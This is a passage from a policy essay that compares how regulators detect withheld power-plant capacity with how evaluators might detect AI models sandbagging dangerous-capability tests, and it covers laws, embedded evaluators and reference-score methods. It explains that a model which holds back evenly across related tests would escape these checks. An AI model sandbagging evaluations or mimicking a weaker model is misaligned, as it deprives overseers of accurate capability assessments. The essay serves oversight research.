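The rules leave few ways to do this unnoticed. The owner of an existing unit who wants to skip the auction must, with some exceptions, formally opt out and state whether the unit will keep operating, close temporarily or retire. If the unit does take part, its exit bid normally can't exceed a fixed threshold. An owner who claims to need a higher bid has to send Ofgem a memorandum with the directors' reasons, evidence that the directors made the decision, and an analysis of the unit's finances.

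In its letter of August 5, 2025, Ofgem reminded companies that an exit bid should be no higher than their best estimate of the extra revenue the unit needs to break even. It said they should also document how they arrived at each bid and set each one independently, unless units really share costs. Ofgem didn't accuse anyone in the letter, but a company that receives such instructions before an auction will find it harder to plead ignorance afterwards. A calculation written before the bid is also better evidence than an explanation written after an inquiry begins. A dishonest company can still choose pessimistic assumptions about future energy prices, but it has to record them, and Ofgem can compare them with the forecasts the company gave its lenders.

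Even with these rules, the owner knows more about the plant than the monitor does. A must-offer duty covers only available capacity, and the owner initially declares what is available. The German cartel office had legal powers and a short list of dates to examine in its 2024 inquiry, but it still could not be certain about every outage. The rules make a false declaration riskier and create more records, but they are seldom enough on their own to prove that a particular outage was false.

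### What the law asks of AI developers

No law quite imposes a must-offer rule on AI developers, which would require them to show the most that a model can do. The closest equivalent is the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. Developers that sign it commit to using state-of-the-art elicitation in their evaluations to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during testing. The code gives sandbagging as an example of such deception. Their elicitation should also match what realistic malicious users could manage, and the model should have the same tools in testing as it will have in use.

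This covers both the developer who doesn't try hard enough and the model that holds back, but it is much less precise than New York's tariff. Whether a power plant sustained 600 MW for the required period can be measured, while two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a week of prompt-writing was state of the art. Signing is also voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act itself goes further in letting the Commission evaluate a model directly, request access for this purpose (including to source code), and fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

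American state laws focus on honesty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, also penalises false statements by large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $1 million for a first violation in New York, rising to $3 million for later ones.

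These laws should deter a developer from reporting a low score it knows is wrong, but they would do less about a developer that ran a weak test and described it accurately. If a company gives the model one attempt and no tools, and discloses this, its report may contain nothing false. California and New York have in effect adopted FERC's ban on misleading information without a must-offer duty. The penalties are also weaker than those in New York's electricity tariff, which increase with the size of the company's fleet and its effect on the price. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, for which a $1 million fine could cost less than delaying a release by a day.

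Legislators could borrow more from power markets. Developers publish high scores on programming and science tests to attract customers, so they want to show a model at its best in those tests, as a plant owner does in a capacity test. A rule could require them to use at least as much effort and computing power in dangerous-capability tests as in the tests they advertise. It could also require a derating notice for models. If a new model scored lower on a dangerous skill than its predecessor, or than its related skills suggest, the developer would have to explain why, and an evaluator could check the explanation. If the developer cited unlearning, for example, there should be a dated training record.

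### Evaluators inside the companies

Checking such explanations requires access. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists reasons why this is not enough, including evaluation awareness. Apollo, which studies deception by AI models, also points out that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, long before the public sees it.

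METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more permanent arrangement and compared it to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

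Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The company argues that it can't make all the relevant information public, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but can show it to outsiders who then report their conclusions. The team has six members and works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) states that Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

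The first results show the value and limits of this access. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models in question had been low. But after seeing the private data, it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

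*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. The company stated publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. This kind of discrepancy matters most near a threshold, and readers of the public version could not see it, although nothing here suggests that Anthropic lied.

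Readers still can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out. A court would give limited weight to an expert who worked on those terms, but the public at least knows that evidence is missing and whether it mattered.

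OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary, and the assessors have published some of them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions on Apollo's reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to leave out confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

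That last condition would look odd to a market monitor, because employees often know when a test was half-hearted, and here the company decides whether their account counts. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics told NPR that the pilots fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The assessors cannot read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

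Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a few models and can read their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Transluce takes no payment. It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and it will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined.

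All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, worries that evaluators have a reason to be lenient if they want to be invited back, and argues that their own independence standard can't address this. More than 100 researchers and others had tried to set minimum standards in September with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that called for full editorial control and no payment contingent on findings. Those conditions cover money and editing, but the developer still decides whether to invite an evaluator.

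PJM's market monitor once had a similar problem. In 2007 its head, Joseph Bowring, then a PJM employee, told FERC that managers had interfered with his work. A settlement the following year moved his unit into a separate company, Monitoring Analytics. Its duty to report to FERC and the state commissions is now part of PJM's federally regulated tariff, so PJM can't end that duty by dismissing the monitor. AI evaluators would need something comparable in law before their access was as useful as a monitor's.

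### Duties and the model itself

Most of these duties could bind a developer that hides what its model can do, but not a model that holds back on its own. An evaluator can tell the model to do its best, but there is no penalty for disobeying, and a model that has learned to sandbag will presumably ignore the instruction.

The developer can still have a duty to hand over whatever an evaluator needs to test the model without the model's cooperation. That would include raw chains of thought, checkpoints (copies saved at intervals during training) and permission to train a copy on the task. Checkpoints could work somewhat like a plant's earlier capability tests. If a model could do a task halfway through training but can't at the end, someone should have to explain the loss. OpenAI has agreed to let METR sample checkpoints from its largest reinforcement learning run and run METR's own elicitation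 experiments, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. The aim is to find misaligned behaviour rather than hidden skills, but looking for hidden skills would require much the same access.

A developer may refuse some of this access for good reasons, such as the risk that its model's weights leak. New York's rule for unjustified closures suggests how a regulator might respond. The regulator could treat the model as if it had crossed the capability threshold, and require the stronger safeguards, until the developer provided the access or settled the question another way. The developer could still refuse, but refusing would no longer get it lighter safeguards.

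## Comparisons with a cost or capability benchmark

An investigator who doubts a plant owner's declarations can check them against estimates. Fuel prices, plant efficiency and demand are largely public, so the investigator can estimate what electricity would have cost in a competitive market and how much the plants should have produced. Economists did this repeatedly for California's 2000 electricity crisis, but they disagreed about what the differences between the estimates and actual prices and output meant.

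### California in the summer of 2000

California opened its wholesale market in April 1998. The state's three large private utilities sold most of their gas-fired plants, about 18,000 MW, to five companies from outside the state. The utilities then had to buy power for most of their customers in daily auctions and in the real-time market. Regulators held the retail price of that power at about $60 per megawatt-hour, so customers had no reason to use less when the wholesale price rose, and the utilities bore the loss.

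In the summer of 2000, California's wholesale electricity prices were nearly 500% higher than in the same months of the two previous years (Joskow and Kahn, 2002). Innocent causes of the increase included more expensive natural gas, higher demand and less power arriving from neighbouring states. In *A Quantitative Analysis of Pricing Behavior In California's Wholesale Electricity Market*, Paul Joskow, an economist at MIT, and Edward Kahn, a consultant, examined how much of the increase these causes could explain. Southern California Edison, one of the utilities that had to buy the power, commissioned the research.

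### Building a competitive price

The calculation starts with the cost of running each plant:

marginal cost = gas price × heat rate + permit price × emission rate + other running costs

A plant's heat rate is the amount of fuel it burns for each unit of electricity. Joskow and Kahn give heat rates for Alamitos 4, a 320 MW steam unit in the Los Angeles area. On most days in June 2000, it ran at about 65% of capacity and burned 13 million British thermal units (Btu) per megawatt-hour. With gas at $4.99 per million Btu, the fuel cost was $65 per megawatt-hour. On three Sundays it ran at about 15% of capacity and burned nearly 17 million Btu per megawatt-hour, which raised the fuel cost to $84.

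Plants around Los Angeles also needed a tradeable permit for each pound of nitrogen oxides (NOx) they emitted. At $10 a pound, the price Joskow and Kahn used for June, permits added $10 per megawatt-hour to the costs of a plant emitting one pound per megawatt-hour, and $50 to those of a plant emitting five. Fuel costs differed by a factor of about two between the best and worst plants, but emission rates differed by a factor of up to 50. When permits became expensive, the dirtiest plants therefore became by far the most costly to run.

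The analyst then makes several adjustments, ranks the plants by cost, and finds the one that would have met the last megawatt of demand. Joskow and Kahn reduced each plant's capacity by its historical rate of forced outages, so a 300 MW unit with an outage rate of 5% would count as 285 MW. They counted wind farms at 20% of capacity and limited hydroelectric plants to 8,500 MW. They also added 3% to demand for the reserve that the grid operator adjusts from second to second, and up to $3 to the price for other reserves.

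In *Identifying the Exercise of Market Power*, Joskow and Kahn (2001) revised their first estimates after criticism. The table shows both versions of the benchmark in dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Month in 2000 | Actual price | Benchmark, first version | Benchmark, revised | Revised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 61 | 47 | 59 | 2 |
| June | 167 | 63 | 77 | 90 |
| July | 118 | 68 | 60 | 58 |
| August | 180 | 122 | 81 | 99 |
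| September | 126 | 104 | 83 | 43 |

The actual price almost matched the benchmark in May but was more than twice the benchmark in June. The May result is some reassurance that the method doesn't find market power everywhere.

The benchmark is less certain than a figure like $77 makes it seem. The August estimate fell by $41 between the two versions because the second recounted imports, wind, reserves and the capacity of certain plants. The change involved no new facts about the companies' conduct. The estimate also depends on how many levels of demand are used to calculate it. The June price before reserves was $54 with ten levels and $74 with 100. Costs climb steeply as demand approaches capacity, so a few extreme hours raise the monthly average, and a calculation with too few levels understates their effect.

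The June gap is too large for errors of this size to eliminate. Joskow and Kahn's revision also raised the figure for the actual June price from $120 to $167, by including real-time sales and reserves as well as the day-ahead auction. With the old price and the new benchmark, the gap would still be $43. The September gap is more doubtful, since it was only $11 in the first version.

### Dividing up the bill

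Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, used a similar benchmark to explain why spending on wholesale electricity in California rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 (June to October) to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 21% of the increase to higher production costs and 20% to competitive rent, the extra profit that cheap plants earn when an expensive plant sets the price, even if nobody withholds anything. They attributed the remaining 59%, about $4.1 billion, to market power.

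That last share is a residual, meaning whatever the model of a competitive market couldn't explain. Borenstein and colleagues acknowledge that it also includes bad judgment and confusion among generators or the people running the market. But they found long periods in which prices stayed close to marginal cost, which should not have happened if the market's design had been raising prices all the time. They also found that spending would have tripled between the summers of 1998 and 2000 even under perfect competition.

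The residual can become large without companies suddenly behaving worse, because a company that always cuts output by the most profitable amount gains little when there is plenty of spare capacity and a great deal when there is almost none. In *Pricing and Firm Conduct in California's Deregulated Electricity Market*, Puller studied individual companies from 1998 until late 2000. For much of that time, their behaviour was fairly consistent with the Cournot model, in which each company chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given. They were slightly less competitive in 2000, but changes in costs and demand explained more of the price rise than changes in conduct did.

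Timothy Brennan's *Mismeasuring Electricity Market Power* raises a more basic objection to comparing prices with running costs. The most expensive plant on the system also has to recover the cost of building it, and nobody would build such a plant if the price never exceeded its running cost. Prices above marginal cost are therefore normal in some hours in a healthy market, and a price test would wrongly count those hours as abuse. Brennan suggests looking directly at whether companies withheld supply.

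### The output gap

Joskow and Kahn also subtracted each company's actual output from its capacity, using hours when the price was above $120 per megawatt-hour, well above the running cost of most plants. They called the difference the output gap. Most of the data came from the Environmental Protection Agency, whose pollution monitoring system records the hourly output of most steam units, so the figures didn't depend on what the owners had told the grid operator about outages.

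The table covers southern California in June 2000, for hours when the real-time price exceeded the cutoff.

| Owner | Capacity (MW) | Average output (MW) | Output gap (MW) | Gap as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynegy | 2,000 | 1,002 | 998 | 50% |
| Reliant | 3,487 | 2,221 | 1,266 | 36% |
| AES/Williams | 3,681 | 2,482 | 1,199 | 33% |
| Duke | 733 | 594 | 139 | 19% |

Some of this capacity was idle because the grid operator pays plants to stand by as reserves. Joskow and Kahn therefore subtracted reserves that the operator hadn't called on. They also looked closely at five June days with enough demand to need every plant that could run. On four of those days, the operator had to cut off customers who had agreed to interruptions.

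On June 15, for example, the plants in southern California produced 6,524 MW of a possible 10,977 MW, leaving 4,453 MW unused. Reserves accounted for 1,800 MW of that. The other 2,653 MW, about a quarter of total capacity, was unexplained. Over the five days, the unexplained amount ranged from about 2,400 to 3,000 MW. Similar plants elsewhere in the country lost around 4% of their capacity to forced outages, which would be less than 500 MW here.

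Most of the gap on June 15 came from steam units that their owners had not switched on, while small gas turbines that cost more to run and polluted more were producing power. Redondo Beach 8, a steam unit with low emissions, stood idle on seven of the 14 high-price days in the study. If the unit worked, an owner with no influence over the price would have run it before any of the turbines. But the seven days were consecutive in the sample, so a long repair could also explain them.

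### Duke as a comparison

Duke Energy had reportedly sold 90% of its output forward, so it had little to gain from a higher spot price. Duke had the smallest output gap relative to capacity of the four companies, and all four steam units at its South Bay plant ran on each of the 14 days.

Duke's forced outage rates were also low. South Bay's rate was 1.1%, compared with 1.8% when a utility owned the same plant and 3.6% for similar plants elsewhere. Joskow and Kahn accept that Duke may have been better at running power plants, but they consider the difference in incentives a better explanation.

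Duke is a useful comparison because it faced the same weather, gas prices and market rules as the other companies. If a badly designed market had made it impossible to run old steam plants sensibly, Duke should have struggled too. But this compares one company, with only one steam plant in the region, against three others, and Duke supplied both the 90% figure and the outage rates. The comparison supports the case for withholding but does not settle it.

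### What else can look like withholding

The main critics of this work were Scott Harvey and William Hogan, a Harvard professor. Hogan's publication list, *Papers*, includes a response from April 2001, *On the Exercise of Market Power Through Strategic Withholding in California*, and another from that December. According to Joskow and Kahn's summary, Harvey and Hogan argued generally that a flawed market and the uncertainty it created could explain everything that looked like withholding. They also pointed to several specific causes.

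A steam unit costs money to start, and it has to run at a minimum level through the night to be ready for the afternoon. A price above its running cost for one hour may not cover those expenses. Harvey and Hogan gave the example of Alamitos 2, which ran on June 17 and lost money over the day. So owners may have kept other units off to avoid similar losses.

Joskow and Kahn repeated the calculation for all 14 high-price days. They found one loss in 660 unit-days, the case Harvey and Hogan had chosen. The unit lost $1,721 on a Saturday when the day-ahead price exceeded $120 for a single hour.

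Uncertainty makes the start-up problem worse. Owners must decide whether to start a unit hours before they know demand, and a wrong guess later looks the same as a decision to withhold. Joskow and Kahn replied that honest guesses should be wrong in both directions. Some owners would have started units that turned out not to be needed, and there would have been many losses instead of one.

This reply is good but incomplete. The count of 660 includes only units that ran, so it would miss the decisions of a cautious owner who left every doubtful unit off. But caution is a poor explanation for the worst days. On June 15, the average day-ahead price was $331, several times the fuel cost of an inefficient steam unit.

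Emission limits create a different problem. If a plant may emit only a certain amount in a year, each hour it runs in June uses up an hour it could have run in August, so its owner, like the owner of a reservoir, may sensibly wait for a better price. Joskow and Kahn dropped July, August and September from their revised withholding analysis because of this objection. They argued that owners could not have known in June that extreme prices would last all summer, so a price above $120 should have been enough to make most of them run their plants.

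Reserves were another possible explanation for the output gap, and they may explain it in northern California. The gap there averaged 895 MW, less than the reserves the operator had bought, and Joskow and Kahn drew no conclusion about that region.

Even when a breakdown is real, as with the leaking boiler tube, declaring a forced outage can be a matter of judgment, according to plant operators who spoke to Joskow and Kahn. The operator weighs the risk of continuing to run the plant against the benefit. Since that benefit includes money, Joskow and Kahn saw no reason why an outage's effect on the market price should not also enter the decision.

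### No single outage, but too many

Joskow and Kahn conceded that their method could not show that any particular unit had stayed off for strategic reasons. "All of the outages may have been forced," they wrote. They based their argument on the total number of outages. One plant in four can break down at once, but this is very unlikely when the usual rate is one in 25, and even less likely when the companies with the most to gain have the most breakdowns. They concluded that a gap this large should shift the burden of proof to the generators, who would have to show that their outages were real.

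This seems right for opening an investigation, but less so for imposing a penalty. The excess of outages can be overwhelming evidence that somebody withheld capacity while giving almost no indication of who did. An owner whose boiler really failed on June 15 would face the same suspicion as one that invented a fault, though it could at least produce repair records. For Reliant, one of the three companies with large gaps, the recordings about its June 2000 shutdowns later provided better evidence.

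*Statement of Professor William W. Hogan* (Hogan, 2001), testimony to a US Senate committee, proposed a remedy that did not require deciding whether generators had withheld power. Hogan recommended requiring them to offer their power at prices capped in relation to their costs, while still paying all of them the market price. If generators had been withholding power, this would stop them. If power was really scarce, the cap would do little to lower prices, and Hogan thought forcing prices down would only make the shortage worse. Both sides of the dispute had commercial ties. Hogan's statement disclosed a long list of consulting clients, including Mirant and Williams, which sold power in California, as well as utilities and grid operators.

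The critics later produced their own benchmark. *A Hazard Rate Analysis of Mirant's Generating Plant Outages in California* (Harvey, Hogan and Schatzki, 2005) used pre-crisis data to estimate how a plant's risk of breakdown depended on its use. Mirant's plants ran harder during the crisis, so the model predicted more outages than usual. The actual outage rate was significantly lower than predicted.

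This is good evidence that Mirant did not invent breakdowns on a large scale, but it has little bearing on Joskow and Kahn's main finding. Mirant's plants in their data were in San Francisco and the north, areas about which Joskow and Kahn had drawn no conclusion. The outage model also can't detect a company that leaves a working unit switched off without reporting a fault, or one that offers its output at an inflated price.

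### What could play the part of cost for an AI model

To copy this method, an AI evaluator would need a reference score, which is the score a model should reach on a test according to other evidence. The shortfall is the reference score minus the actual score. A model has no equivalent of fuel costs, so the evaluator has to find something else that predicts ability.

**Training compute**, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the closest equivalent to a power plant's fuel. Among models built with a single developer's methods, it can predict results well. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described forecasting the model's success rate on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI also reported that some abilities were hard to predict. On one task, models had done steadily worse as they got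 larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A capability benchmark is harder for an outsider to set, because developers often don't publish how much compute they used. They also differ in how much ability they get from the same amount of compute, just as plants differ in heat rate. An engineer can measure a plant's heat rate, but the AI equivalent keeps changing as training methods improve.

**Related benchmarks** avoid this problem by predicting a model's score on one test from its scores on others. Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto showed in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024) that a few underlying factors explain most of the differences between models' scores on standard tests. Using those factors, they could predict GPT-4's performance as an agent, carrying out tasks in several steps, from its results on simpler tests. A tester could similarly predict a model's hacking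 score from its scores in programming, mathematics and general computer knowledge.

A model's score can be compared with the scores of **earlier versions**, since many of the developer's practices stay the same between versions. Joskow and Kahn similarly compared outage rates at Duke's plants with the rates at the same plants under their previous owners. But an earlier score is a poor benchmark if the earlier model was also sandbagging.

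**A composite index** combines many tests into one number. The research group Epoch AI publishes one called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Suppose a hacking test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, and a model has a capability of 150 according to its other results. Its reference score is then 73%. If it actually scores 40%, the shortfall is 33 points.

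### How large the errors are

Whether 33 points is suspicious depends on how far off such predictions usually are. David Owen of Epoch AI measured this in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), using results from eleven model architectures to predict the scores of models with ten times as much training compute. The predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and by an average of 18 points for individual tasks.

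These figures allow a rough estimate of how large a shortfall must be to suggest sandbagging. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the evaluator accepts a false alarm for one honest model in 20, the shortfall has to exceed about 12 points for a broad average and about 37 for a single task. The model in the example would exceed the threshold if 40% were its average over a broad set of hacking tasks, but not if it were its score on a single task.

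Later work gives little reason to expect much smaller errors. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined existing data on how performance on particular tasks changes as models grow. Performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases, and small, seemingly harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

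Govind Pimpale and colleagues compared six forecasting methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). Their preferred method used a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons, then used that rating to predict its benchmark score. They forecast that at the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The best published results at the end of 2025 were about 81%, so the forecast was about six points too high, which is respectable for one made nearly a year ahead.

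The same paper shows why a reference score has to specify the elicitation behind it. The forecast for agents with little elicitation was 54%, which is 33 points below the best-case forecast. A model can therefore have a shortfall as large as the suspicious one in the example because nobody gave it good tools.

Joskow and Kahn's benchmark was imprecise too, but in June the gap they found was larger than the benchmark itself. A company that withholds capacity has to remove enough to move the price, and it gains more when the price moves further. A model that sandbags to stay below a capability threshold has no similar reason to make its shortfall large. If the threshold is 50% and the model's true score is 55%, it needs to lose only a little more than five points, well within the error of any of these predictions. If its true score is 90%, it has to lose just over 40 points, and comparison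 with a reference score has a good chance of exposing the shortfall. The method is therefore most useful for models far above the threshold, where a mistake would also be most dangerous.

### Innocent shortfalls

Harvey and Hogan's objections have close parallels in AI. A cheap power plant is cheap in every hour of normal operation, but a model's abilities can be uneven for reasons other than sandbagging. In late 2025, Epoch AI looked for patterns in benchmark scores after accounting for general ability. The strongest remaining pattern was that some models were good at agentic tasks but weaker at mathematics and interpreting images, while others had the opposite profile. Epoch called this pattern "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most clearly. A reference score that ignored it would make Claude models appear to be sandbagging in mathematics.

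Abilities can also appear abruptly. A ten-step task may give no credit unless the model completes every step. A model that completes each step 80% of the time finishes the whole task 11% of the time, while one that completes each step 95% of the time finishes it 60% of the time. A 15-point difference per step becomes a 49-point difference on the whole task, and an analyst who expected scores to rise in a straight line would see a large shortfall in the weaker model. Scoring each step separately helps, for the same reason that Joskow and Kahn got a better estimate from 100 levels of demand than from ten.

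The hardest innocent explanation to rule out is deliberate safety work. A team led by Kyle O'Brien, with researchers from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for a set of small models. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), reported that the models lacked much of the knowledge in that text but were no worse at unrelated tasks. On a chart of reference scores, such a model would look like a sandbagger, with normal results everywhere except on a dangerous subject, even though its developer would deserve credit for the low score.

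A reference that is too high can also cause errors. If the answers to a public programming test have leaked into a model's training data, its score on that test overstates its ability. The hacking score predicted from it will then be too high, and the model will seem to be hiding a skill it lacks. The evaluator can reduce this risk by using private tests as inputs.

### When the benchmark moves with the suspect

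Joskow and Kahn noticed that withholding might have distorted their benchmark. When companies left clean steam units idle, dirtier turbines ran instead, which increased the demand for NOx permits and possibly their price. Since the benchmark included the permit price, any increase would have raised the estimate of a competitive price and made the gap between it and the actual price look smaller. Joskow and Kahn could not measure this effect, but in August it could have been no more than about $13, the amount permits added to the benchmark, compared with a gap of $99.

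There is no such limit with AI models. If the model in the earlier example held back only on the hacking test, its reference score would stay at 73%. If it also held back on the related tests, lowering its measured capability from 150 to 145, the reference would fall to 62%. At a measured capability of 136, the reference would be about 40%, the same as the model's actual score, and the shortfall would disappear. This method therefore cannot detect a model that consistently imitates a weaker one.

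A dishonest developer is unlikely to choose this strategy, because it wants high scores on the tests that customers read about. A model acting on its own may have no commercial reason to score well, but it would have to imitate a weaker model across many subjects throughout testing. The developer might also notice the weakness and train the model further.

Training compute is a useful but imprecise check because the model can't change it by answering badly. The developer can misreport it, but electricity and hardware bills leave traces. An evaluator could use related tests to detect a model that hides one skill, and compute to detect a model that seems too weak at everything. A model that sandbagged moderately and evenly across skills might still escape both.

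### Using a shortfall

Joskow and Kahn's proposal about the burden of proof suits AI testing better than it suited California, because a developer under suspicion would only have to explain the shortfall. The developer could do so with, for instance, records of data filtering or a test under better elicitation.

A regulator could also borrow from Hogan's capped offers and choose a rule that doesn't depend on the reason for the low score. For example, it could subtract the normal prediction error from the reference score and require stronger safeguards if the result is still above the capability threshold, unless the developer can account for the shortfall. For the model with a reference score of 73% and a threshold of 50%, if the test covers a broad set of hacking tasks and the allowance for error is 12 points, the adjusted reference is 61%, and the developer would have to apply the safeguards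 or explain the low score. If the test is a single task and the allowance is 37 points, the adjusted reference is 36%, and the developer would not have to do either.

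## Conduct-and-impact tests

An investigator who finds a shortfall still has to decide whether it deserves action. Grid operators in New York and Ontario use two tests to decide. The conduct test checks whether an offer departs from its reference by more than a set threshold. The impact test then checks whether that departure moved the market price by more than a separate threshold. Exceeding either threshold counts as "failing" that test, and the operator normally acts only if the offer fails both.

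### Why there are two tests

Suppose the owner of a 200 MW plant offers only 170 MW on a mild night, when other plants with nearly the same costs are idle. The shortfall is 30 MW, or 15%, but another plant replaces the missing power at almost the same price, and buyers lose almost nothing. An operator that acted on conduct alone would spend much of its time on such cases. NYISO's *Criteria for Imposing Mitigation Measures*, part of New York's tariff, similarly justifies the impact test as a way to "avoid unnecessary intervention" in the markets.

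A test based on impact alone would also work badly, because the operator would penalize owners for ordinary losses of output. On a very hot afternoon, a few missing megawatts can raise the price a lot, and a plant can easily lose that much to warm cooling water or a dirty filter.

Ontario's market monitor, the Market Surveillance Panel (2025), uses a third test in its own work, which checks whether the company made money from the price increase after accounting for its contracts and regulated payments. This matters in Ontario because a provincially owned company with regulated rates controls about 51% of generating capacity, so a higher market price may not increase its profit. The operators' two tests are simpler because they leave out profit, but failing both doesn't prove that the owner meant to raise the price.

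### Thresholds in New York and Ontario

Ontario's Independent Electricity System Operator (IESO) introduced its current tests when it relaunched the province's market on May 1, 2025. IESO's *Market Rule Amendment Proposal Form* (2024) sets out the thresholds in full, under section 22.15 of chapter 7 of the market rules. Both operators use stricter thresholds where full transmission lines limit competition. If a table cell gives two figures, the lower one applies. Ontario's prices are in Canadian dollars.

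| | New York, general | New York, congested area | Ontario, general | Ontario, designated congested area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from one generator | 10% or 100 MW | 10% or 50 MW | 10% or 100 MW | 2% or 5 MW |
| Missing from one company's generators together | 5% or 200 MW | 5% or 100 MW | 5% or 200 MW | 5 MW |
| Price increase per megawatt-hour | 200% or $100 | Set by a formula | 100% or $50 | 50% or $25 |

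New York's formula uses the area's average price and number of congested hours over the past year. New York also has a conduct threshold for plants that produce less than NYISO instructed. A plant may fall short by as much as it could normally adjust its output in 15 minutes. One that can change its output by 3 MW a minute may therefore fall up to 45 MW short, unless one of the fixed limits is lower.

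These figures are largely conventions. IESO's *Stakeholder Engagement Pre-Reading* (2020), an early design paper, based its thresholds on "best practice in other jurisdictions". It proposed a 1 MW limit for a single generator in a congested area, but IESO later loosened that limit.

New York treats capacity as withheld if the owner derates it without justification or never offers it. Scheduled maintenance and forced outages don't count, although NYISO may verify that an outage was forced. The conduct test can therefore find capacity that is missing without an explanation, but checking whether an explanation is true takes records and inspections.

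### Reference quantities in use

To find out how much capacity is missing, the operator needs a reference quantity, an estimate of how much the plant could have offered at the time. In the 2020 design, IESO would start from the plant's installed capacity, or from its own forecast for wind and solar, and subtract outages and deratings. A dishonest owner could therefore hide withheld capacity by reporting a false outage. If the operator accepts that a fault has taken out 100 MW, the reference quantity falls by as much as the offer did, so there is no shortfall to test.

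According to an IESO tender notice, the operator sets reference quantities in consultation with the owner, who may ask for an independent consultant to review them. This review can correct honest errors, such as an estimate for a hydroelectric plant that assumes more water than the river carries.

A reference based on the owner's past behaviour can drift. New York's preferred method for offer prices uses a plant's accepted offers over the previous 90 days, so an owner could try to raise its own reference by raising its offers slightly each month. NYISO uses only offers from competitive periods and can discard any that would pull the reference far from the plant's marginal cost. Ontario's 2020 paper proposed a similar safeguard for the daily limits that owners place on a plant's output. The reference would be a 30-day median that left out any day on which the plant had failed both tests. An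 AI evaluator who uses earlier models' scores as a reference could likewise leave out any model with an unexplained shortfall.

Tests need a default for cases where the required documents are missing. IESO's *Post Go-Live True-Ups for the Renewed Market* (2025) proposes a new default for the number of times a plant can start in a day, which would apply when the owner doesn't supply those documents. The default would fall from 10,000 starts to one. IESO describes the one-start limit as the most permissive, so an owner who sends nothing would get the most lenient treatment. For dangerous capabilities in AI, the default should go the other way, so that a developer who provides no records gets the highest plausible reference score.

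### Five generators at 198 megawatts

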